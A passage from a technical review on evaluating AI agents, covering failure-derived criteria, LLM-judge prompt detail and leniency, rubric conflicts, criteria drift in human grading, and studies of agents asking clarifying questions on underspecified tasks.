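Pass-or-fail results can also show which runs are worth reading. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 agent benchmarks and examined runs in which leading models had failed at hard tasks. Two people independently labelled 200 of these runs for 12 kinds of failure, with a kappa of 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 6,028 runs. Its agreement with the reference labels was only moderate (kappa = 0.51).

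Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the most common failures for all three models examined. But agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was below 0.5 for six of the 12 categories, and Shi and colleagues combined those six under "others" in their main results. People may therefore disagree about why a run failed even when they know that it did.

Categories drawn only from failed runs also don't show which faults separate failure from success. If 40% of failed runs contain a syntax error, a developer might decide to measure syntax errors, but successful runs might contain one just as often.

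The failures may also be false. As with the faulty τ-bench tasks, a known outcome is useful only if the test that produced it is sound. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks as candidates for a new benchmark, they rejected about a third as broken. One programming task required particular labels and log messages that were not in its instructions, so a correct solution failed. An evaluator that trusted this result might create a metric for log messages and penalise a good agent.

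### Criteria that stop being useful

Criteria derived from an agent's failures can go out of date when the agent improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) measured this with a system that repeatedly revises an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around its language model.

In each round, a model reads the agent's failed runs and proposes criteria. A judge then decides, without knowing the outcome, whether each run satisfies a criterion, breaks it or never reaches the situation it describes. Only then does the system bring in the outcomes to calculate how useful each criterion is:

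Usefulness = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5N − 0.5R

Among runs where the criterion applies, D is the share of failed runs that break it minus the share of successful runs that do. C is the share of all failed runs that break the criterion. P is the failure rate among runs that break the criterion minus the failure rate among all runs where it applies. N is the share of failures that no other criterion catches, and R is the overlap with the most similar criterion.

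In an invented example, the criterion is that the hotel has the amenity the customer requested. It applies to all 40 runs, before and after the developer fixes the agent's amenity filter.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that break the criterion | 12 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Successful runs that break it | 3 of 20 | 3 of 30 |
| D | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
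| C | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| P | 12/15 − 20/40 = 0.30 | 1/4 − 10/40 = 0 |

Before the fix, this criterion explains most of the failures. Afterwards, it gives almost no help with the ten that remain.

A criterion is equally uninformative if nearly every run breaks it. If all 40 runs did, D and P would both be zero, since the criterion would not separate the failures from the successes. The system rejects a new criterion if more than 90% of all runs and more than 90% of successful runs break it. It also asks the model to make overly broad existing criteria more specific. For example, a better version of "Adapts its strategy when previous actions fail" specifies what the agent should do after the same action has failed twice with the same error.

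Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the system using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on tasks not used in the revisions.

| Type of task | No criteria | Criteria fixed at the start | Criteria updated each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 23.1 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| Knowledge work | 44.0 | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.8 | 55.6 | 63.9 |
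| Writing code | 65.1 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.8 | 44.4 | 53.7 |

Updated criteria did better than fixed ones on every type of task. On knowledge work, the researchers also tracked how many current failures the criteria caught, and the fixed ones caught fewer and fewer in later rounds. They conclude that fixed criteria can be worse than none, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the average scores with fixed criteria and with none differ by only 1.4 points, and fixed criteria did better on three of the five types of task. The test sets are also small, with 36 to 100 tasks each.

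A criterion that no longer explains failures may still be worth keeping for a regression evaluation, where the developer hopes no run will break it. Chen and colleagues' system sets aside a criterion if fewer than 5% of runs break it for three rounds, and brings it back if the share reaches 15%. AutoLibra can keep its old metrics unchanged and add new ones as the agent changes, which also lets a developer compare versions by the same measures.

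### What an evaluator can do without labels

An evaluator with traces but no outcomes can still calculate how often runs break a criterion and how much two criteria overlap, but not D, C, P or N in the usefulness formula, because those four depend on which runs failed. Without comments, AutoLibra's procedure could likewise neither mark behaviours as positive or negative nor measure coverage.

An evaluator can judge for itself which behaviours are bad, and it will often be right, but even a reasonable judgement can be wrong. For example, nearly anyone would mark a coding agent down for repeating a failed action, yet this behaviour predicted failure on the benchmarks but not in real projects.

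These methods therefore support a narrower claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make for EvalAgent. Once somebody has supplied comments or outcomes, models can find specific, measurable behaviours in traces, including some that experts had overlooked. But choosing which signal to supply already partly defines success. Naik and colleagues' criteria suit a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank, while code survival suits one who wants code that people keep. When the request is generic and the traces are unlabelled, the evaluator has to make that choice itself.

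Some traces contain a little feedback in the form of user replies. An evaluator could look for these before falling back on its defaults, but it would have to interpret them carefully. In Wang and colleagues' data, segments followed by a complaint had almost the same success rate as the rest, as did segments followed by a change of direction from the user. Segments followed by a request to save or submit the agent's work had a success rate three points higher.

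## How more detailed criteria change a judge's verdicts

After choosing a metric, an evaluator must decide how much detail to give the judge that applies it. It could define the same metric with a single question ("Does the hotel suit the request?") or a page of conditions about distance, dates and taxes. Extra detail can change which run ranks higher, how many runs pass, and how often the judge agrees with people. One of these can change a lot while the others stay the same.

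### Ten runs under two criteria

In an invented example, a judge scores ten runs of the hotel agent from 0 to 100, and a run passes with 70 or more. The short criterion only requires a suitable hotel. The detailed criterion also sets a maximum distance from the place the customer named and requires a price that includes taxes.

| Run | Short criterion | Detailed criterion | Would the developer accept it? |
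|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 91 | Yes |
| 2 | 93 | 86 | Yes |
| 3 | 90 | 79 | Yes |
| 4 | 87 | 73 | Yes |
| 5 | 84 | 66 | Yes |
| 6 | 81 | 62 | Yes |
| 7 | 77 | 55 | No |
| 8 | 73 | 49 | No |
| 9 | 58 | 31 | No |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | No |

The judge puts the runs in the same order under both criteria, but the pass rate falls from 80% with the short criterion to 40% with the detailed one. The judge agrees with the developer on eight of the ten runs in both cases. It wrongly passes runs 7 and 8 under the short criterion, and wrongly fails runs 5 and 6 under the detailed one.

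A more detailed criterion can change which of two agents scores higher, even if it ranks the individual runs in the same order. Suppose an old version of the agent produced runs 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and a new version produced the rest. The new version wins by five passes to three under the short criterion but loses by three to one under the detailed one. The two versions tie at three passes each by the developer's own standard.

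### Sixty judge designs

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) found a similar pattern in real judges, though with a much smaller change in the pass rate. The judges marked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the verified solution, and returned "correct" or "incorrect".

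The 60 designs combined ten models, two levels of reasoning effort and three prompts. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction, the short one added some guidance and four examples, and the long one added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong approvals:

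Leniency = wrong approvals ÷ (wrong approvals + wrong rejections)

In the invented example, leniency is 100% under the short criterion and 0% under the detailed one. Leniency isn't a pass rate, and a judge that makes only one error in a thousand can still have a leniency of 100%.

Each row of the next table covers 12,000 verdicts. The last two columns follow from the published error counts and leniency rates.

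| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Average accuracy over all 60 designs was 96.5%. The long prompt prevented 81 wrong approvals but caused 150 more wrong rejections, tripling their number. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would not notice this increase. Leniency fell by 28.9 points, but the share of answers that judges approved fell by only about two points.

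The effect depended on how much the judges disagreed about an answer.

| Answers | Number | Leniency, base prompt | Leniency, long prompt | Fall in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 designs agreed | 429 | No errors | No errors | None |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 70.2% | 12.6% | 5.5 points |
| Fewer than 90% agreed | 47 | 82.7% | 72.5% | 9.9 points |

Leniency dropped most in the middle group, where nearly all the designs agreed. This group had few errors to begin with, so 125 extra wrong rejections changed the ratio greatly. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made more than half of the group's errors under the long prompt. But verdicts changed most on the 47 ambiguous answers.

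Some of the extra rejections may not be errors. The long prompt required sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer, so a judge that followed it would reject a correct answer with a serious mistake in the working. For the first two groups, however, the researchers treated the majority verdict of the 60 designs as the truth. If most designs approved an answer with flawed reasoning, a judge that rejected it would be counted as wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a longer explanation from that of a stricter standard.

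The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was marking answers from another Gemini model and may have favoured them. The long prompt lowered leniency for all ten models except Claude Sonnet 5. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, and compared the results with people's ratings. People agreed with each other more about sentiment (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about toxicity (0.68). Prompt detail made almost no difference to the sentiment ratings. For toxicity, the long prompt reduced the judges' average deviation from people's ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Much of that improvement came from one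 unusual rating scale, and without it the deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.11. The longer prompts also contained example ratings, which showed the judges how people rate such sentences.

### An earlier test with trivia questions

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had already varied the judges' prompt on a task where people almost never disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and judges compared the answers with lists of accepted ones. Two of the four judge prompts, of 45 and 58 tokens, contained only a request for a verdict. A third, of 245 tokens, added guidelines, and the fourth, of 301, added examples as well.

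The three strongest judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, agreed with people about equally well under all four prompts, though agreement rose slightly as the instructions got longer. The weaker judges got worse, possibly because they couldn't follow so many instructions. These models are now old, and we can learn little about current judges from the weak ones. The strong judges' result is easier to apply to current judges, because the strong judges already understood what a correct trivia answer is.

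Even for trivia questions, an evaluator has to decide how complete an answer must be. The human markers had a rule that "December" is wrong if the accepted answer is "December 20". The judges' standard prompt left out this rule, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of such incomplete answers, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

The same study has the clearest evidence that a judge can rank models well and still pass too many or too few of them. One of its methods, string matching, used no language model and marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer word for word. String matching and a small judge model, Mistral 7B, both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. But string matching scored the models much too low, and Mistral 7B scored them too high. With a pass mark of 70%, five of the nine would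 pass on the human marks, one on string matching's and eight on Mistral 7B's.

### Context about the user

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied requests such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on who is asking. They took 1,881 such requests from five benchmarks and had models write follow-up questions with possible answers, about nine per request. For the coffee question, an answer might establish that the user has high blood pressure.

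Evaluators then compared answers from three pairs of models. In one condition, neither the answering models nor the evaluators had the context. In another, only the evaluators had it, and in the third, both did. Five judge models evaluated all the requests. People evaluated 100 examples for each pair and condition, with three people per example. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model in the pair won. The rest were ties.

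| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Evaluators only | Evaluators and answering models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

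The middle condition, in which only the evaluators saw the context, is the fairest test of added detail because the answers were the same as without context. The judge models changed their favourite in two pairs and went from an even split to a clear preference in the third, while people's favourite stayed the same in all three. People's favourite did change in two pairs when the answering models also had the context, but the answers were different in that condition, so the result also reflects how well each model used the context.

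Context therefore changed the ranking of models, as Malaviya and colleagues conclude, but the only evidence that it does so through its effect on the evaluator alone comes from judge models. These models may have used the follow-up answers as a checklist. With context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 points among the judge models and by 3 to 5 points among people, though the increase among people could be due to chance. Both groups also relied less on style and formatting to justify their choices.

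A model also invented the context, so the change in ranking doesn't show that the new ranking is right. With a different imaginary coffee drinker, the same judge might have preferred the other answer.

### How closely judges follow detailed criteria

Added detail can help only if judges follow it, and more recent studies find that they do so unevenly. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the numbers assigned to a rubric's levels but kept the definitions. A judge that relied only on the definitions would give equivalent scores, but the reversal affected every judge tested to some degree.

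Another measure is how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria explain its overall verdict. If the judge follows its rubric, some formula that combines the scores should predict the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites results in which the scores explain between 10% and 74% of the variation in verdicts, depending on the judge. For the judge at the bottom of that range, careful wording of the criteria would have had little influence on the verdict.

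Much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from partly met criteria, where judges can be stricter or more lenient than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the violations that experts found in research plans, but accepted only 22% to 49% of the items that experts considered met. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which covers agent runs, a judge and three psychologists gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. When they differed, the judge most often gave full credit where the psychologists gave half. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement with people was about 20 points higher when judges had no middle option and could only pass or fail a criterion, although any two raters will agree more often when they have fewer options.

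A judge can also apply a different standard from people even when both use the same criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three language models the same criteria as human raters for essays, dialogues and other texts. On six of the seven sets with graded levels, all three models gave lower average scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow unwritten conventions. A teacher who marks learners' essays, for instance, may expect a certain number of mistakes.

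Examples can convey such conventions. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added background and three essays with human scores to rubrics for student essays. On one assignment, GPT-4o's correlation with the human markers rose from 0.36–0.50 to 0.47–0.55, depending on the criterion, but Llama 3.1 70B did not benefit. On a second task, checking whether answers followed instructions, examples made little difference to either model when it judged each criterion separately. They may have been less useful there because they came with different questions from the answers being judged, whereas the example essays answered the same assignment as the essays being marked.

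Detail that comes from a model has a different effect. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply rubrics to summaries, medical conversations and dialogues. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced almost no gain, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not improve (a change of −0.007, give or take about 0.03). On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

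The rewriting evidently gave the unclear clauses a fixed meaning, but it differed from the experts' reading. This is the most worrying result in the group for an automated evaluator, because judges that agree with one another look reliable even when they disagree with experts.

### Criteria that conflict

Detailed criteria may also conflict, and the judge then needs their relative importance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric rewards two options, cost, a definite choice and brevity, so each answer meets two criteria. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the last two do.

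Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results of two answers on five criteria and told them to name no winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion. With reasoning switched off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Whenever a model kept its choice after the answers swapped places, it had chosen the answer that met more criteria. With reasoning switched on, models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements in a related test.

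However, better reasoning can't supply a weight that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol judged the actual answers using a rubric that didn't specify how to weigh the criteria, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Likewise, if a judge evaluating the hotel agent has to choose between a cheap room and a room with a pool, it may decide how much the pool is worth without telling the developer.

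### The pass mark under a generic request

These results are compatible because some tasks define a good answer more fully than others. When the judge has an accepted answer to compare with, the task implies nearly the whole standard. A longer prompt mostly repeats criteria a strong judge would apply anyway, so it can change only the verdicts on borderline cases. When reasonable users would want different things, the prompt has to supply the standard, and its content matters much more than its length. That is why judges did so much better with the expert rubrics on RubricBench's hard pairs of answers.

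An evaluation of the hotel agent contains some metrics that need little explanation, such as "The quoted price matches the pricing tool". Others need more detail, such as "The hotel is close to the beach", which leaves the judge to decide whether a 15-minute walk is close. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, which is sensible for the price metric but not for the beach metric.

When a request is generic, the judge decides how good the agent's work must be to pass, even if the evaluator appears to have set the standard. EvalAgent's template sets the pass mark at 0.7, but the judge decides what counts as 0.7. Even a specific request lists the qualities to check but doesn't define how good each must be.

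The pass rate from such an evaluation is therefore a weak basis for a launch decision. It is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent, if the judge model and its prompt stay the same. A developer who switches to a newer judge between releases could mistake a stricter judge for a worse agent. Even with the same judge, the comparison can depend on where the pass mark falls, as in the ten invented runs, so the developer should read the runs just above and below that mark before trusting a small difference.

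An evaluator could fill in the missing detail itself, for instance by defining "close" as within 500 metres. This would probably make its judge more consistent. But the developer never chose 500 metres, and that is easier to overlook when the criteria give a precise figure than when they use a vague word.

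## Finding out what the user wants

A developer can make a generic request more specific only if they already know what they want. Studies of people writing criteria suggest that they often don't fully know what they want until they have looked at some results. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to guess, ask, or show the developer something to react to.

### Criteria that change during grading

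*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check, in code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

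Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The task was to extract up to three well-known names, or "entities", from each of 100 tweets. The prompt specified the output format and ruled out hashtags, so participants started with much more detail than a request like "evaluate this agent" provides.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided that only most entities had to be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink the hashtag rule after seeing outputs that gave "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

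Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they form and revise those criteria by grading.

Participants also meant different things by the same words. Two had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted hashtagged names left out altogether and the other only wanted the # symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. More grading would not have helped the first participant, because all the candidate programs looked only for the symbol.

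Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely. Participants adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, so a new model or prompt could start the process again. That is plausible, but 40-minute sessions are too short to show how long drift lasts. Revised criteria also aren't always better. Someone who accepts "most" instead of "all" may understand the task better, or may only have lowered the standard to suit the outputs, much as the dietitians' and teachers' criteria moved towards what they had just read.

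The study also supports inferring criteria. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. Participants typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. So GPT-4, now a very old model, could draft a good but incomplete list of criteria from the prompt alone.

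In a separate test, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool, on 100 product descriptions. They chose four criteria for EvalGen, while SPADE generated nine checks. EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE's about 24, and both tools wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two tools did equally well, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. The researchers had also graded the outputs, so their criteria were more likely to match the grades. A developer who chooses the criteria and later judges the results has the same advantage over an automatic tool.

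### What people change when they refine criteria

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) observed 15 IBM practitioners as they wrote criteria for article summaries, answers from a staff help chatbot and invitations to an office party. A judge model applied the criteria, and participants revised them until satisfied, running 131 evaluations. When the judge scored outputs one at a time, the most common change was making the criterion more specific (37%), followed by switching judge models (18%).

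The instructions for the invitations named the quality to measure, inclusiveness, much as a specific request in AgentEvalBench does. Participants still disagreed about what inclusiveness meant. Some wanted the email to mention every major holiday, others wanted it to mention no particular culture, and one checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget.

More specific criteria sometimes fitted only one example. One criterion for summaries required the price and sale date of a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, which made it useless for any other article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples while they write criteria. For the hotel agent, that means showing queries about several cities and amenities rather than ten queries about pools in Miami.

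Some participants changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations. One said that the judge had been more accurate and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. These participants may have learned something, but people can also abandon a correct verdict after reading a fluent explanation, and the study had no independent standard to tell the two apart. Growing agreement between a developer and a judge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has learned what the developer wants.

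These were small studies of people judging short texts, and agent runs take much longer to read. But they make it unlikely that a longer first request could contain everything the evaluator needs. A developer might carefully ask for hotels that match the location, dates and amenities without considering what the agent should do when the only hotel with a gym costs three times as much as the rest.

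An inferred metric can reveal a requirement the developer hadn't stated, even if the metric is wrong, because the developer sees a verdict and objects to it. A precise metric that needs correcting may therefore be more useful than one too vague for anyone to question.

Practitioners seem to disagree about when to define success. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* advises developers to define success before they write a skill, a package of instructions for an agent. But OpenAI's examples include whether the agent ran the expected commands, which a developer can often specify in advance. It is harder to define what makes a good hotel suggestion without seeing some suggestions.

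### Three policies for a generic request

The simplest policy is to make assumptions and proceed. Under EvalKit's instructions on skills.sh, the assistant must do this and explain in its plan how the user can refine the request if the defaults don't suit. The assistant must stop and wait for the user if it can't get current documentation for the evaluation library, but not if the request doesn't state a purpose.

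In the ten invented hotel searches, an evaluator that proceeds without asking the user would probably measure amenities and report 60%. A developer whose company requires the cheapest room would see a poor score for an agent that had succeeded every time. The developer can correct this quickly by reading the metric's definition, but may start repairing a working agent if they read only the score.

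The evaluator can also ask the user first. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of forms for documenting how people use language models as judges, has users consider what they are trying to evaluate and what a perfect scenario would look like. These questions help users reflect, but a developer in a hurry may answer "accurate and helpful", which does little to narrow the choice of metrics. An evaluator can ask better questions by first working out how each likely answer would change its metrics.

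| Question | Likely answers | Effect on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hotel have the requested amenity if a cheaper one lacks it? | Yes, or no: always the cheapest room | The agent scores 6/10 or 10/10 |
| What will you use the result for? | A launch decision, or finding faults | A pass mark, or a list of failed runs with causes |
| Among hotels with the amenity, should the agent pick the cheapest? | Yes, or no | A different metric, but 6/10 either way on these runs |
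| Should the hotel be in the right city? | Yes | None |

The evaluator should ask the first two questions, postpone the third until it finds a run where the answer matters, and never ask the fourth.

Whether even a good question is worth an interruption depends on the cost of a wrong guess. Let p be the chance that the evaluator's default is wrong, L the time the developer would lose as a result, and c the time it takes to answer. If the answer would prevent the mistake, asking saves time on average when

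pL > c.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer wants the cheapest room, and answering a question takes five minutes. If a wrong metric would lead to two hours of needless work on the agent, asking prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes. If the developer would notice and correct the mistake in ten minutes, asking prevents an average loss of only two minutes, so the evaluator should proceed without asking. Criteria drift weakens the case for asking in advance, because the developer's first answer may also be wrong.

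skills.sh's *Writing Evals*, a different set of instructions, recommends inspecting the code and inferring everything possible before asking. This avoids wasting the developer's time on questions such as whether the agent handles loyalty points.

The third policy is to propose metrics, show sample verdicts and revise. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a skill from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. The skill has a coding assistant read the agent's code, look for patterns in any available traces and propose abilities to test. The assistant then interviews the developer, who comments on the proposals and approves each evaluation. The tool that Husain describes starts from errors instead. As a person annotates traces, the tool updates a list of failure types and checks earlier records for each new type.

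For the hotel agent, the most useful samples are the four runs on which the two candidate metrics disagree. In one, the agent recommended a $140 hotel without a pool when one with a pool cost $165. The developer marks this run as a failure, so a pool is worth at least $25. In another, the agent recommended a $140 hotel without a gym, and the only hotel with one cost $390. The developer hesitates, then decides the agent should have offered both hotels and explained the difference. Neither candidate metric contains that rule, and few developers would have thought to include it in their first request.

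The evaluator then adds the rule, applies the new metric to all ten runs and shows the developer any verdicts that changed. Otherwise, some runs would be scored with the old metric and others with the new one. The evaluator should also collect the developer's verdict on each sample before showing its own, because EvalAssist's participants readily changed their minds.

Later comparisons also need care, because the standard used for grading can change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compared people's ratings of machine-generated ideas from two periods and used control ideas to estimate how much the raters' standards had shifted. A developer could regrade a few old hotel searches alongside those of each new version. If the old searches now get lower marks, the standard has changed, and lower marks for the new version may not mean the agent has got worse.

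### Evidence from agents given incomplete tasks

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether evaluators choose better metrics when they ask questions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on agents that had to do tasks with information missing.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took well-specified tasks from three benchmarks and removed details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. They ran agents on these incomplete versions and selected 285 of them. In one condition, agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table gives the percentage of tasks in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

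| Model | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

Asking recovered more than half of the loss for GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models, and a little under half for the two Gemini models. These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary vague requests, because on half of these versions agents had always failed without the missing detail. On simulated office work, asking added only 4 to 7 points. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%.

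Asking more questions brought diminishing gains. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy, that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, or nothing about the user's availability. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when told the user was busy, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When told nothing, it asked 186 questions and its score rose by 23.3 points. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and its score rose by 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions came with another 6.6 points, and the next 80 with only 2.3.

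Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, examined which kinds of missing information most harm agents' performance. They adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and kept to the original constraints, including any that the request no longer stated.

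| Missing information | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete version. They assume that one question would have gotten the agent all the missing information, so these estimates may be too high.

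The row for constraints is the most relevant to an evaluator. Agents finished as often as before but almost always broke a rule that nobody had told them. If the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty, the estimates imply that they asked in roughly 4% of these runs, compared with about 30% when the goal was missing. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but a task still looks complete when a constraint is missing. Similarly, an evaluator that doesn't know about a company's price policy can write sensible metrics and working code without noticing a gap.

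How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. How often an evaluator asks may likewise depend heavily on instructions such as EvalKit's.

The two studies differ on whether vague information is worse than missing information. Huang and colleagues found lower success with missing information than with ambiguous information in all three categories. But in a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly harmful, because it led to confident wrong assumptions, while leaving the detail out entirely might have prompted a question. "Evaluate this agent" could have the same effect, since it sounds like a complete instruction.

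Agents can sometimes find the missing requirement without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* tested 16 models on 205 simple-sounding requests on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earphones. The agent should also switch on mono audio and centre the sound balance, which it can discover by reading the settings. Agents could not ask questions, and the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in only 48.3% of scenarios. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this score doesn't show how often agents fail at everyday requests. A common fault in the 156 partly successful runs the researchers examined was acting without first exploring the phone. An evaluator should similarly read the system prompt and tool descriptions before it guesses or asks.

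The wording of questions matters too. In LHAW, the most common fault was combining several questions in one. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, found that agents mostly worded their questions well but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask. Their main weakness in wording was leaving out options visible on the screen. An evaluator would make a similar mistake if it asked "What matters to you?" without showing the metrics it was considering.

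These results probably overstate what an evaluator would gain by asking. LHAW's simulated user always knew the missing detail, because the researchers had removed it from a complete request. A real developer may not have decided on that detail yet. A test that scored evaluators against AgentEvalBench's specific requests, with a simulated developer who knew them, would have the same weakness. To account for criteria drift, researchers would need real developers to grade runs before and after seeing the metrics.

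### The case for proceeding without questions

A developer who types a short request may want a quick first result, and an evaluator running overnight may have nobody to ask. If the traces already exist, revising the metrics takes little work, because the evaluator can apply a new metric to them without running the agent again. A developer who can't yet answer a question about trade-offs may also answer it easily once they have a result to disagree with. Six of EvalGen's nine participants started this way, asking for suggested criteria straight away.

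The argument depends on the developer looking at the runs. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, warn that evaluation tools push people towards generic metrics and full automation before they have looked at their data. If the first result is a single plausible score, the developer may never revise it.

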